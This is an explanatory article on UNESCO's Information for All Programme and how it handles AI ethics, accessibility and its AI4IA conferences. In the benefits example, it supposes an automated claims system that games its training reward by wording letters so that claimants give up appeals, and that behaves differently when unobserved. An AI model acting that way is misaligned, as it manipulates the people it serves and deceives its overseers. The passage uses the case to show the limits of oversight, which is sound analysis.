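# UNESCO's Information for All Programme and artificial intelligence

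## The programme, its council and the Strategic Plan 2023–2029

The Information for All Programme (IFAP) is an intergovernmental programme of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's member states created it in 2001 to discuss information policy and cooperate on giving everyone access to information and knowledge. In *Panel Session*, Queau, Radoykov and Plathe (2002) introduced the programme to a computing conference on behalf of UNESCO's Information Society Division. They said it would foster debate on the "political, ethical and societal challenges" of a global knowledge society and carry out projects that promote equitable access. The phrase "knowledge society" reflected the view that information plays a growing part in generating wealth and development, so people without access to it miss out on both.

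The programme began with five areas of work: information policy, training, institutions that serve as gateways to information, tools for processing and managing information, and information technology in UNESCO's fields. The statement of purpose included ethics, but none of the five areas was devoted to it. When the programme's governing council first met, in April 2002, one of the more urgent subjects it discussed was the loss of internet pages, which were disappearing every day and leaving no record.

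The list of areas has changed since then. International Publishers Association's *IPA Vice President at 13th UNESCO IFAP Council* gives the six priorities of the current plan:

- information for development, meaning the use of information to support development policy;
- information literacy, the ability to find, judge, use and create information;
- information preservation, which covers the digital preservation of libraries, archives and museum collections;
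- information ethics, the ethical, legal and social questions that information technology raises;
- information accessibility, meaning whether information is available, affordable and in a usable language and format;
- multilingualism in cyberspace, the presence of many languages online.

Artificial intelligence is not one of IFAP's six priorities, so any work on it has to fit under one of them. Most of them can include it. A biased model can count as a matter of ethics, a speech-to-text tool as accessibility, an unreliable chatbot as literacy, and machine translation as multilingualism. The choice of priority affects which questions people ask first. For example, people who treat AI as an accessibility problem will start by asking who can use it.

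### Who decides what

The General Conference, made up of all UNESCO member states, elects the IFAP Council's member states and can amend the Council's statutes. In November 2019 it did both, according to India Education Diary's *Pledging support to those most in need* (2020), electing a Council of 22 states and cutting the Council's Bureau, the smaller group that meets between sessions, from eight members to six. Each Bureau member represents one of UNESCO's broadly regional electoral groups.

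The Council supervises the programme, elects the Bureau and endorses documents. In March 2020 it unanimously re-elected Dorothy Gordon of Ghana as chair, with Belgium, Jamaica, Malaysia and Russia as vice-chairs and Oman as rapporteur. Jamaica's place went to Cordel Green, the executive director of the country's Broadcasting Commission (Jamaica National Commission for UNESCO, *New Vice Chair, IFAP*, 2020). Green was still a vice-chair in 2025 (Souza Meyerholz and Klazar, *AI4IA Conference Report 2025*, 2025). Green also chairs the working group that runs Artificial Intelligence for Information Accessibility (AI4IA), the programme's yearly AI conference, so the person most closely tied to IFAP's AI events has been part of its leadership for over five years.

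The Council can endorse a text and urge governments to use it, but the accounts of its sessions contain no decision that obliges a state to do anything. Moez Chakchouk, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication and information, fairly described its reach when he told the March 2020 session that IFAP was an "intergovernmental fast-track to achieve policy consensus". The General Conference, not the Council, adopted UNESCO's best-known text on AI, the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, in November 2021.

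UNESCO staff form the secretariat, which organises meetings and publishes issue briefs for governments. The IFAP Secretary also directs UNESCO's work on digital inclusion, policies and transformation. Marielza Oliveira held both posts in 2023, and Guilherme Canela had taken over both by May 2026.

Each priority area also has a working group of experts. Russia chairs the one on multilingualism. According to Bulgaria's Ministry of Transport and Communications, the group on information literacy supports training, develops tools and indicators, and promotes the subject in school curricula. These groups advise and persuade. The accessibility group, for example, "proposes" principles to policymakers in its issue brief, and its 2023 conference report opens with a disclaimer that the speakers' views should not be attributed to UNESCO or to the group itself. A speaker who calls for AI rules at one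 of these conferences is therefore not speaking for the 22 governments on the Council.

National committees are supposed to carry out the programme in each country, but states decide whether to have one and use them for their own purposes. Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, reported that its member Yevheniia Kravchuk had become deputy chair of the Ukrainian committee, whose work covers all six priorities. Kravchuk added two aims that IFAP does not list: countering Russian disinformation together with UNESCO and ending Russia's membership of the organisation. Russia has its own national committee, which runs international conferences in the programme's name.

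### Two borrowed frameworks

Two sets of ideas from outside the six priorities recur in IFAP's documents. The older set comes from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which governments held in two phases, in 2003 and 2005. UNESCO and three other UN bodies coordinate the follow-up to all 11 "action lines" in the summit's plan. UNESCO itself facilitates six of them, including those on access to information and knowledge, cultural and linguistic diversity, and media. The 2005 phase, in Tunis, also led to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN discussion meeting, as Media Rights Agenda's *UN Secretary-General Renews 2026 Internet Governance Forum Multistakeholder Advisory Group Membership* recounts. The summit's 20-year review (WSIS+20) has dominated IFAP's calendar lately. The UN General Assembly has endorsed the review's outcome, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunication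 agency.

The other framework, the ROAM principles, is UNESCO's own. Its General Conference endorsed them in 2015 as a standard for the internet, which should respect human *rights*, be *open*, be *accessible to all*, and develop with the *participation* of governments, companies, civil society and users. UNESCO later turned the principles into indicators that a country can use to assess its internet, and added an X for cross-cutting issues such as gender equality.

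ROAM is the main link between IFAP's older vocabulary and AI. UNESCO's *Global Challenges for Information Accessibility* (2026), the accessibility group's issue brief, cites an earlier UNESCO publication, *Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies*, for the claim that the four principles extend beyond internet governance and can serve as a foundation for the ethical and rights-based governance of AI. Using them suits an intergovernmental body because member states have already agreed to them and need not negotiate new ones. But the principles date from a time when the main worry was who could get online and on what terms. A government can use them to ask good questions about access to an AI system or about who had a say in its rules, but it needs more than the principles to find out whether the system works as its developer claims.

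### How the plan came about

In March 2020 the Council expected to follow its existing plan for two more years while it prepared the next one. Substantive work on the new plan began at the 11th session, which 22 member states held online from 22 to 25 September 2020 on a theme drawn from the pandemic. IFACCA's *UNESCO IFAP set to deliberate on challenges in building inclusive knowledge societies* (2020) announced the session as the meeting where the programme "begins shaping a new strategic plan".

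The 12th session took place nearly three years later, in Paris and online, on 21 and 22 June 2023. UNESCO published the Strategic Plan 2023–2029 the same year. The 12th session probably adopted the plan, since no other regular session fell between the 11th and the plan's publication, but there is little direct evidence. UNECA's *12th session of the Intergovernmental Council for the Information for All Programme* (2023) gives a date and a place but no agenda, and Russia's statement to the session does not mention a plan. By late September 2023 the programme was promoting its "new" plan at a conference on electronic government. None of these sources names the session that adopted the plan.

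### What the plan covers, and where AI comes in

The conclusion of UNESCO's 25-page plan, *Information For All Programme (IFAP)* (2023), commits the programme to speeding up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to working in line with the WSIS process. It also commits the programme to more cooperation with all relevant stakeholders on the six priority areas. None of these commitments refers to AI.

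The remaining evidence on AI comes from people who run or promote the programme, and their descriptions of the plan vary with the occasion. On 28 September 2023 Oliveira, then IFAP Secretary, addressed the programme's AI conference. UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence for Information Accessibility (AI4IA) Conference Report 2023* (2023) summarises the speech as saying that the plan aims to strengthen universal access to information and to protect human rights "in the context of AI and sustainable development". Oliveira's example was a project with a Jamaican community radio station to make the station's archives accessible. The project fits IFAP's work on preservation and accessibility, but the summary does not explain its connection to AI.

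For the same international day, which the UN devotes to universal access to information, IFAP and Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre that studies the information society, organised a workshop for governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. The plan was described differently there. ICEGOV's *Enhancing capacity to implement evidence-based assessment and policy improvement in Latin America* (2023) presents it as stressing access to "verifiable, accurate, relevant and timely information", then discusses measuring digital inequality and training policymakers. It does not mention AI, and neither does the issue brief's account of the plan, which lists privacy, open access, universal design and the inclusion of women, young people, the elderly and people with disabilities. The brief's closest reference to AI is the phrase "frontier technologies", which appears where it explains the purpose of its series.

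Later descriptions link the plan more closely to AI. ITU's *Foster AI accessibility for building inclusive knowledge Societies* advertised an IFAP workshop at the 2024 WSIS Forum on accessibility through AI and on ethics, and described it as "aligned with" the Strategic Plan. In July 2025, IFAP held a session at the forum on digital public goods, meaning software, data and content that anyone may use. According to ITU's *Harnessing digital public goods and fostering digital cooperation* (2025), the plan aligns with the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement that counts open AI models among such goods. The plan's drafters finished a year before governments agreed the compact, so this alignment cannot show that they had open models in mind. The session's outcome document, UNESCO's *Harnessing digital public goods and fostering digital cooperation* (2025), returns to the older idea that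 information is a public good, and calls for literacy, connectivity and support for the people who produce content.

The plan seems to have been broad enough for its staff to include AI when that suited the audience or the year. Plans of this kind usually work this way, and this is no criticism of the staff. But readers can learn very little from the phrase "aligned with the Strategic Plan" about what governments agreed to do about AI.

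### A test from June 2023

One of the few public national statements is from Russia, which addressed the 12th session on 22 June 2023. Russia was a member of both the Council and the Bureau, and chaired the working group on languages. OpenAI had released ChatGPT seven months earlier, and the new systems were most obviously strong in language, so Russia's statement was a likely place for a member state to raise AI with the Council.

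*Intervention of the Russian Delegation at IFAP Intergovernmental Council meeting in UNESCO* (2023), by the Permanent Delegation of the Russian Federation to UNESCO, lists activities and does not mention artificial intelligence. Russia had set up a national committee for the International Decade of Indigenous Languages, and in July 2022 had brought 150 experts from 44 countries to Moscow for a conference on mother tongues. It had prepared an almanac on the preservation of ethnic languages and held another conference in December. Two weeks before the session, 150 experts from 48 countries had met in Khanty-Mansiysk, in western Siberia, to discuss the effects of information and communication in the digital age. The only mention of technology in connection with the group's own work is that it looks for tools to make language preservation more efficient, "using advanced IT".

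One delegation's speech is weak evidence about 22 governments, and a country reporting on its own conferences has good reason to discuss only those. Russian experts may well have discussed machine translation in Khanty-Mansiysk. Still, the statement suggests that in mid-2023 a state could give the Council a full account of its work on languages online and see no need to mention AI. Three months later the programme's Secretary described the plan as protecting human rights in the context of AI. The staff and the working group on accessibility had taken up AI before the governments did.

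### From the 13th session to the 14th

The Council met again on 23 and 24 April 2025, according to UNESCO's *13th session of the Intergovernmental Council for the Information for All Programme* (2025). *Updated IFLA-UNESCO School Library Manifesto Endorsed by the UNESCO Information for All* (2025), from Stephen's Lighthouse, reports that the Council unanimously endorsed an updated manifesto on school libraries, which UNESCO shares with the international library federation IFLA. The Council also endorsed a Manual of Operations, which sets out how states nominate experts to the working groups and is meant to revive the national committees. The publishers' association presented its work on copyright, the freedom to publish and accessibility at the session.

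Neither decision concerns AI, and there is no public record of one that does. UNESCO's event page for the session has no documents, so the Council may have discussed AI at length without any record of it there. The manual could matter for AI indirectly, because a working group's expertise on the subject is limited by that of the people governments send. Governments need a clear nomination procedure to send better ones.

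The General Conference filled seats on its subsidiary bodies on 10 November 2025, according to the Permanent Delegation of Japan to UNESCO (2025). UNESCO's *Extraordinary sessions of the IPDC and IFAP Intergovernmental Councils (Elections)* (2025) lists a three-hour slot on 1 December for elections in both the IFAP Council and the council of a sister programme on media development, but does not include the results. By May 2026 the chair was Ambassador Salih Abdullah.

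Abdullah opened an orientation meeting for more than 80 delegates on 20 May 2026, in the programme's 25th year. *UNESCO IFAP focuses on digital inclusion* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that the delegates discussed how UNESCO's information mandate could respond to a changing "digital and AI ecosystem". More than three years into the plan's term, the programme was still recruiting people to carry it out, and UNESCO asked states to set up national committees and nominate experts under the new manual.

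A lack of money may explain some of this. These accounts give no budget or staff figures for IFAP or its work on AI, but UNESCO as a whole faced possible cuts in 2025. In April its Executive Board, which oversees the organisation between General Conferences, was reviewing budget scenarios for 2026–27. Both zero-growth versions would cut every sector's nominal allocation, according to *IFAG* (Helgesen, 2025), a presentation by the head of UNESCO's oceanographic commission. In October Board members were still worried about finances and the withdrawal of member states, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025). A programme whose Secretary already runs another directorate is poorly placed to take on a large new subject in such a period.

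The Council is also limited by how rarely it meets. In 2002 UNESCO's staff expected it to meet every year. UNESCO's *14th session of the Intergovernmental Council for the Information for All Programme* lists the 14th session for 20 and 21 May 2027, 25 months after the 13th. The Bureau could in principle act between sessions, but it does not meet often either. Russia's statement of June 2023 referred to the decisions of the Bureau's 33rd meeting, and the 35th was due on 17 June 2026. If the meetings are numbered in order, the Bureau held at most one in the three years between.

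## Artificial intelligence as a question of information ethics

AI fits under information ethics more easily than under any other IFAP priority because the definition of information ethics is not tied to a particular technology. Kuhlen (2011), in *Ethical Foundations of Knowledge as a Commons*, takes this definition from a draft code of ethics that an informal group wrote at the invitation of the IFAP Bureau. Under this definition, information ethics is critical reflection on ethical principles in the information society, especially on how people produce, store, distribute and use data, information and knowledge. This covers machine-learning models as well as library catalogues and search engines.

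UNESCO was working on information ethics long before it took up AI. *In Search of a Code of Global Information Ethics* (Capurro and Britz, 2010) describes the "INFOethics" congresses that UNESCO held in 1997, 1998 and 2000. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) then gave ethics its own action line, C10, which calls for promoting the common good and preventing abusive uses of information technology. UNESCO leads the work on C10. Its 2014 summary of ten years of that work, *10-Year WSIS Action Line Facilitator's Reports on the Implementation of WSIS Outcomes*, covers privacy, government surveillance, big data and internet-connected objects, but does not mention AI. In July 2018, 42 people from 18 countries attended an IFAP conference in Cape Town. UNESCO's *Report on the International Policy Dialogue on IFAP Priority Areas* (2018) lists eleven conference themes, of which the closest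 to AI was the "Fourth Industrial Revolution".

### The working group

IFAP's Information Ethics Working Group approaches AI through the data it uses. UNESCO's *Information Ethics Working Group* describes how phones, satellite navigation, "intelligent" fridges and implants in the body produce huge amounts of data, which feed AI applications. The group warns that without ethical and legal reflection, this could undermine many human rights. It aims to consider which direction technologies should take and what kind of society people want to live in.

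Its chair, Yves Poullet, is an emeritus professor at the University of Namur and sits in the litigation chamber of Belgium's data protection authority. *Beyond AI Ethics UNESCO Recommendations* (Poullet, 2021), his slides for a workshop in Nairobi in August 2021, divides the risks of AI by who bears them. Individuals can lose control of their personal data, profiling can harm whole groups, and AI can affect a society's democracy. Poullet was also concerned about opaque systems that rely on statistical correlations. They may predict well even when nobody knows what caused a particular result, which makes human control and accountability harder. This also limits people's autonomy, since they can hardly contest a judgement if nobody can give the grounds for it.

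The group has 15 members from Qatar, South Africa, China, India, Canada and elsewhere, including Cordel Green, the IFAP vice-chair. Their subjects include disinformation, facial recognition, health-care robots and automated cars.

In the Nairobi slides, Poullet counted more than 60 documents on AI ethics and picked out four: the OECD's 2019 recommendation, a Council of Europe study of December 2020 on the feasibility of a legal framework, the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for a regulation, and UNESCO's draft Recommendation. The slides don't compare the four closely, although their legal force differs greatly. The Commission's proposal became the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, while UNESCO's text is voluntary. Poullet praised the UNESCO draft as "very complete and courageous". The slides list nine of the draft's ten principles, omitting fairness and non-discrimination, probably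 by mistake.

Poullet tasked the group with writing a full commentary on the Recommendation, holding conferences with local partners, setting up discussion platforms in each UNESCO region, and making videos. It has done the most work on the conferences and recordings. It held a brainstorming session in Brussels in April 2022, a workshop in Hyderabad that September and a session on generative AI at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum. It also offers free online lectures with two partner institutions. Its lists of events and publications run to 2023, and the publications list contains no commentary.

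### Who wrote the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

The initiative for the Recommendation came through COMEST, UNESCO's independent commission on the ethics of science and technology, and neither the working group nor the IFAP Council wrote the text. COMEST completed a preliminary study in 2019, which UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) describes as the technical basis for the General Conference's discussion. The Conference asked for a text in November 2019. The Director-General appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020, and they had a first version by May. UNESCO then consulted experts from 155 countries, the public, and companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft (UNESCO, 2020).

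According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), 48 member states then sent comments on the draft, and 102 took part in the negotiations of April and June 2021. Between the two sessions, delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. Some states did not want to add to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the negotiators agreed not to describe access to information, IFAP's central subject, as a right. They agreed the same for being informed about algorithmic processing, but still described privacy as a right.

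The text that the General Conference adopted that November, UNESCO (2021), has four broad values, eleven areas of policy and ten principles:

- **proportionality and no harm:** an AI system should do no more than a legitimate aim requires, and nobody should use one for social scoring or mass surveillance;
- **safety and security:** those responsible should prevent unwanted harm and protect systems from attack;
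- **fairness and non-discrimination:** the benefits of AI should be accessible to all, and people should have a remedy against biased decisions;
- **sustainability:** governments and companies should keep assessing AI's social, economic and environmental effects;
- **privacy and data protection:** these apply from the collection of data to its deletion;
- **human oversight:** a person or legal entity is always responsible, and life-and-death decisions should as a rule stay with people;
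- **transparency and explainability:** people should know when AI has informed a decision and be able to get the reasons;
- **responsibility and accountability:** audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers should support both;
- **awareness and literacy:** the public should learn about AI and the value of data;
- **shared and adaptive governance:** companies, civil society and marginalised groups should take part alongside governments.

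IFAP's part in the drafting seems to have been small. The working group writes that it "has brought its expertise" to the Recommendation but does not explain when or how. In recounting the successive drafts, the rapporteur credits the 24 experts, the member states and UNESCO's secretariat. When delegates asked the secretariat to explain its role, the assistant director-general for social and human sciences answered. IFAP belongs to a different sector of UNESCO, communication and information. Members of the group may well have commented during the consultation, as many other specialists did.

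The social and human sciences sector also leads in applying the Recommendation. By May 2024 more than 50 countries were applying it, according to UNESCO's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2024). They used a readiness assessment, which examines how prepared a country is, and an ethical impact assessment for AI systems. The figure comes from the announcement of a meeting on AI, held under the summit's ethics action line and moderated by someone from the sector. UNESCO's *WSIS+20 Review Action Lines*, a 2024 slide deck, includes COMEST and the Recommendation among the action line's milestones over 20 years, but nothing by IFAP.

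IFAP describes its role as supporting the Recommendation's implementation. Its visible support consists mainly of teaching and discussion. For example, *UNESCO's humanistic approach to information ethics*, a set of slides by Xianhong Hu of the IFAP secretariat, presents the Recommendation under IFAP's ethics priority and uses the Recommendation's principles to raise questions about generative AI, such as who is responsible for it and whether anyone can explain its output.

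### An example: claims for a public benefit

Information ethics dealt with public benefits before it dealt with AI. In February 2009 UNESCO co-sponsored a workshop on the ethics of electronic government for African officials in Magaliesburg, South Africa. Capurro and Britz report that one aim of the initiative was to make applying for entitlements quicker and simpler without giving up openness and fairness.

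Suppose a welfare agency trains a model on ten years of disability benefit claims and uses it to approve or refuse new ones. The training reuses medical details that claimants gave the agency to obtain a payment. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, the agency needs a legitimate aim and a valid legal basis for processing personal data, and it should assess the effects on privacy.

If the model rejects a woman's claim, she should learn that an AI system was involved and be able to obtain the reasons. Those reasons can be hard to provide, because the model may have rejected her claim for resembling others that officials once turned down, which does not give her a reason she can answer. She should also be able to put her case to a named member of staff who can review and correct the decision. If the dispute goes to court, the judge needs to understand how such a system can discriminate. Hu's slides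 advertise a free course on this for judges, in seven languages.

Some people will be at a disadvantage before they can appeal a decision. If officials used to refuse rural applicants unfairly, a model trained on their decisions may learn to do the same. An online form in one language will exclude people who cannot read that language or have no internet connection. The Recommendation asks governments to attend to the needs of people with disabilities and different language groups, and to reduce inequality between urban and rural areas.

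Answering these questions would not show whether a capable system pursues the goals its developers intended. Suppose the agency replaces the model with a system that gathers evidence, writes to claimants and closes cases on its own. The developers want it to pay everyone who qualifies, but during training they reward it for cases that stay closed. The system could learn to discourage appeals, since that also keeps cases closed. Its letters might be accurate, give reasons and name a member of staff, but still be worded in a way that leads people to give up.

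Finding such a fault requires testing how the system behaves when it has no sign that anyone is checking, and studying what it has actually learned. The principles on safety, audit and human oversight give a government grounds to demand this technical work but no method for doing it. The Recommendation leaves ultimate responsibility with humans, which helps to establish who must answer for the harm but does not reveal that the system is causing it.

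### Do non-binding principles achieve anything?

Critics have complained about the vagueness of UNESCO's ethical texts since before the Recommendation. The *Proposed Code of Ethics for the Information Society*, a draft from about 2007, invited governments, companies and others to sign up voluntarily and allowed them to withdraw. An African regional meeting called its passage about privacy "too general" and wanted the roles of individuals, organisations and governments to be clearer. In the 2021 negotiations, Singapore made a similar point about a sentence on sharing code or datasets where AI seriously threatens human rights. The sentence did not specify who should receive them, and Singapore warned that such a general requirement could harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity.

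The Recommendation's vague wording matters more because nobody can enforce it. It asks for transparency that is "appropriate to the context", so the welfare agency could withhold its reasons to prevent fraud and still claim to have complied. The claimant could not sue on the basis of the Recommendation alone and would need a national law. UNESCO noted in its 2024 review of the ethics action line that many institutions want governments to make rules for AI instead of relying on companies to govern themselves.

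In March 2010, more than a decade before the Recommendation, the governments on the IFAP Council discussed the draft code of ethics and decided that it should ideally be non-binding. Kuhlen reports that the Council thought states would find a set of principles easier to adopt and could then use it as a reference for their own codes. UNESCO's 2020 working document makes the same case for the Recommendation on AI. States do not ratify a recommendation, but it is meant to influence their laws, and they report on their progress, generally every four years. Poullet likewise noted that the text is "non binding" but calls for measures to put it into effect.

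The 2021 negotiations give this reply some support. Russia and Iran wanted a passage on open data to refer to domestic legislation. A large majority refused, arguing that the text was non-binding and would respect national law anyway, and that the addition would weaken the passage. In this case states could accept stronger wording because it did not bind them.

In the same negotiations, Russia objected to the emphasis on evaluation and wanted the readiness and impact assessments to be available only on request. Other states pointed out that they had already added a phrase limiting UNESCO's work to "interested Member States". A government that does not want outsiders to examine its AI systems can therefore decline the assessments. UNESCO's figure of more than 50 countries shows that many governments are interested, but not how many have changed a law. The Recommendation is most useful to governments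 that already want to regulate AI and lack a starting point, and does much less for people whose governments do not want to regulate it.

### Quantum technologies

IFAP has since tried to apply the lessons of AI to quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of atoms and smaller particles for computing, communication and measurement. In 2025 the programme published an issue brief, *Human Rights Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies*, with the European University Institute and a research hub at Sciences Po in Paris. The brief argues that governments should act early, while the technology is immature and they can still influence its design.

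Most of the brief's concerns are familiar from information ethics. Quantum communication could protect messages from surveillance, but a powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most data sent over the internet. Governments had announced $42 billion in public investment by 2023, $15 billion of it from China. The brief warns of unequal access, a "quantum divide" between countries with quantum programmes and those without. It also suggests that existing AI rules may not cover the risks of combining quantum technologies with AI. Its proposals for UNESCO include readiness assessments, which the organisation already uses for AI.

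UNESCO has also divided the work in a familiar way. COMEST produced its own report on the ethics of quantum computing in the same year, which Kettemann (2025), in *Report of COMEST on the Ethics of Quantum Computing*, presents as a continuation of its earlier studies, including the one on AI. IFAP is preparing another policy brief. According to ITU's *Advancing Quantum Safe Transitions*, a 2026 session on moving to quantum-resistant encryption was intended to contribute to it.

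## Artificial intelligence as a question of access and literacy

IFAP's accessibility group starts from people who cannot get the information they need, whereas its ethics group starts from the data that AI systems use. AI can help these people, for example by reading web pages aloud to blind people. They also need access to AI itself, which requires an internet connection, a device and a system that works in their language. Ideally, they would also have some say in how developers build it.

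"AI accessibility" can mean spreading AI tools or using them to make other information accessible. ITU's *Agenda and Programme* lists IFAP's workshop at the 2024 WSIS Forum as involving both the ethics and the accessibility groups, and the workshop's title could have either meaning. A government should know which it is paying for, since the first requires networks and language data and the second requires applications such as captioning.

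A translation tool helps people only if it was trained on their language. At IFAP's 2023 AI conference, Ashok Jhunjhunwala of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras demonstrated BHASHINI, a program that converts speech to text, reads text aloud and translates between languages. Jhunjhunwala said that English is mainly the language of educated and affluent Indians, and that the program lets others use the internet in their own languages.

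Mansi, an indigenous language of western Siberia, is a much smaller case. According to a regional news report, СургутИнформТВ's *От кибербезопасности до мансийского языка* ("From cybersecurity to the Mansi language"), the Russian company Yandex recently added Mansi to its online translator. The report presents this as a way to preserve the culture and does not discuss translation quality. If the translations are poor, the tool gives Mansi speakers little access to information.

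### Connection without access

Tabani Moyo, regional director of the Media Institute of Southern Africa, told the 2026 conference that policymakers wrongly treat connection as access. In the speech, published in allAfrica's *Artificial Intelligence for Information Accessibility (Ai4ia) 2026 Global Conference Panel* (2026), Moyo described people who count towards a government's coverage target but have no control over the terms on which they are online. Moyo set out what they lack in layers, beginning with electricity and hardware. The next layer is a connection good enough to load and compare documents, not just make a phone call. People also need to be able to afford the connection, find material in their language and have a legal right to act on what they find.

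Brazilian figures support Moyo's main point. According to UNESCO's issue brief on accessibility, 84% of Brazilians used the internet in 2023, but only 22% had what researchers at Cetic.br called meaningful connectivity, a measure that also accounts for quality, affordability and context of use.

Moyo argued that AI makes the problem worse, because a system trained mostly on data from rich countries, in a few dominant languages, "automates existing exclusion" on a scale no human gatekeeper could manage. Moyo proposed that excluded people help design such systems from the start, since consulting them on a finished design comes too late. Moyo gave no evidence in the speech on how AI systems perform, and BHASHINI is a counterexample, at least in intention. Whether AI widens or narrows the gap for speakers of a small language probably depends on whether anyone pays to collect data in that language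 and test the results.

### The accessibility brief

Besides availability, cost and language, IFAP's definition of information accessibility covers open-source software, open licences, metadata (the descriptions that help people find a document) and the needs of people with disabilities. A footnote in the issue brief narrows this to the information itself and the channels that carry it, leaving devices and literacy outside the group's remit. But the brief's principle of meaningful connectivity includes both devices and skills. It is right to include them, because a translated web page is no use to someone who has no device to read it on.

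The principles came out of the accessibility group's third conference in 2022, where, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Promoting AI for e-Governance, access to information*, Andrea Millwood Hargrave, later the brief's lead author, presented seven of them. Monica Desai, who then led Meta's policy on connectivity and access, called the internet's availability and affordability "foundational to access" and wanted organisations of disabled people to take part in the process. Desai also became one of the brief's eight authors.

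The final version has eight principles. The table applies them to a hypothetical health ministry chatbot that answers well in the national language but badly in a minority language.

| Principle | What it asks for | What the ministry could do |
|---|---|---|
| Universal design | People with different abilities, skills and devices can use a service on equal terms, preferably free or at the cost of distribution | Let people speak to the chatbot if they cannot read or type |
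| Meaningful connectivity | A fast, reliable connection, a suitable device and the skills to use them | Make it work on a cheap phone with a weak signal |
| Inclusivity | No barriers of language, disability, sex or cost, and a role in governance for underrepresented groups | Involve speakers of the minority language in planning and testing |
| Transparency | Public information about who produces data and on what conditions others can use it | Publish the chatbot's sources and its error rate in each language |
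| Information integrity | Accurate information and protection against tampering | Have health workers who speak the language check the answers |
| Legal conformity | Respect for rights such as privacy and access to information | Protect the health questions that people type in |
| Efficiency | Fast sharing of important information, with systems that can exchange data | Reuse leaflets that hospitals have already translated |
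| Flexibility | The ability to adapt as technology changes | Keep the option of changing supplier |

The principles give the ministry a good checklist, but they can conflict. Launching at once in the national language would help most patients sooner, while waiting for the minority language would be fairer to its speakers. The brief does not rank its principles or set a minimum standard of accuracy. It keeps them "sufficiently high level" for governments to apply in their own way, so the ministry could launch now or wait and, in either case, say it had followed the brief.

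A bad answer can also do more harm than no answer. If the chatbot does not offer the minority language, a mother will probably ask a nurse about her child's medicine, but she may believe a chatbot that gives the wrong dose in fluent sentences. Before the ministry calls the chatbot accessible, it needs native speakers to write realistic questions and people with medical training to mark the answers.

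The project behind Cami, a Canadian chatbot that guides families through complex medical conditions, ran into some of the same difficulties. François Bolduc described it at the 2023 conference, and UNESCO's conference report summarises the talk. Most computer science projects are in English, while Canada also has French, minority languages and many recent immigrants. Training data may omit a local organisation's help because its website is hard to find. Translation would not solve everything, because experts and families may use different words. An analysis of public posts about ADHD found that the two groups' topics overlapped only partly. Families with experience of the conditions helped create Cami, which directs users to specialists and does not replace them.

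AI systems need more text in a small language to perform better in it, and the people who speak the language may want to decide how others use that text. The accessibility brief points to the CARE principles for indigenous data, which include collective benefit and the community's authority over its data. The *Ugra Declaration 2024* (2024), from a Russian conference held in IFAP's name, recommends using indigenous texts and folklore to train AI. It also recommends involving different communities in the design of AI systems, but does not recommend getting their consent to use their texts.

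Most of the brief's national examples describe what a government set up, but few include results. The authors hope readers will share lessons from failed policies, but they describe none themselves. One of its better-supported points is that laws on access to information work best where a dedicated institution oversees them, as UNESCO's monitoring since 2019 indicates. By 2024, 139 UN member states had such laws. The ministry's chatbot would probably also benefit from oversight by an independent body that can test it and publish the results.

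### AI4IA

AI4IA, the accessibility group's yearly online conference, is the largest body of evidence on what people around IFAP think about AI. It had 40 experts in 2022 and more than 75 presenters in 2023. Most talks are recordings that people can watch at any time, and in 2023 the organisers captioned all the recordings.

The conference reports show what interested the speakers, but they do not set out IFAP policy. The 2025 report and the accessibility brief carry disclaimers like the one in the 2023 report, and contributors to the 2025 report write "in their personal capacity". The reports consist mostly of short summaries of talks, and some speakers promoted their own products, so the reports are poor evidence that a tool works.

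The theme of the 2023 conference, whether AI was an existential threat or a tool for overcoming human limitations, went well beyond accessibility. Most of the 24 talks on the theme treated AI as a tool. Sacha-Renée Todd proposed using it to find leaks in Jamaica's water system, and Caleb Gichuhi described a program that scans social media for hate speech and has supported peacebuilders in more than ten countries. The dangers speakers raised were mostly misuse, manipulation and job losses.

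A few speakers did discuss the threat. Lynn Rowe called the dangers of misusing superintelligence "real and significant" and wanted it monitored, but saw equal access as the key to a better future. Émile P. Torres rejected the terms of the debate, arguing that people racing to build artificial general intelligence and people who fear it mostly share a vision of re-engineered humans and space colonies, and disagree mainly about the risk of catastrophe. Torres considers this vision narrow and Western in origin, and thinks the hype around it distracts from the harm AI companies already do. This is a fair complaint about whose ideas get a hearing, but it does not show that the risk is small, since a company can harm people today and also lose control of a system later.

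Tugba Yoldas argued that developers should not yet create AI systems that can be harmed in a morally important way, because people already fail to look after animals and vulnerable humans. Yoldas thought that the Go-playing program AlphaGo was not such a system because its goals were too narrow, but that more flexible systems, such as the software that drives Waymo's cars, came closer. Such systems could also threaten people if their goals did not match human values.

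Two talks on weapons described lethal risk most concretely. Illés Katona said that facial recognition makes mistakes with people of different races, which could be deadly in a weapon that no human supervises. He cited at least one known use of autonomous weapons, in Libya. Sri Kumar, a former Indian army colonel, thought machines would make wars spread more easily because they are cheaper than soldiers and can endure harsher conditions.

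Speakers also disagreed about how much to leave to machines. Ashwini Kotaru looked forward to AI programs that develop other programs while human developers watch, and warned against making decisions out of fear. Paul G. Thompson wanted governments to use AI agents that reason about policy but need a person's authorisation before they act. Thompson's safeguard works only if that person can judge the agent's proposals, which becomes harder as the agent's work becomes more complex. The summaries of these talks do not explain how to test whether an AI system has learned the goals its developers intended.

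By 2025 the conference had returned to its original subject, with the theme "AI Access in Focus". Jamaica Gleaner (2025) announced more than 70 speakers beforehand, while Souza Meyerholz and Klazar counted over 60 in their report. AI safety was one topic in a track on trust, where it meant "safeguards against bias, misinformation, and systemic harm". This definition is broader than the technical study of how to keep AI systems under control, and in practice it could exclude that study.

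In the same track, Mohamed Abdalla argued that the public needs to know who pays AI experts, because many researchers in AI ethics have financial or professional ties to large technology companies. This matters for a conference like AI4IA, which brings together companies, academics and officials and had a Meta executive among its speakers in 2022.

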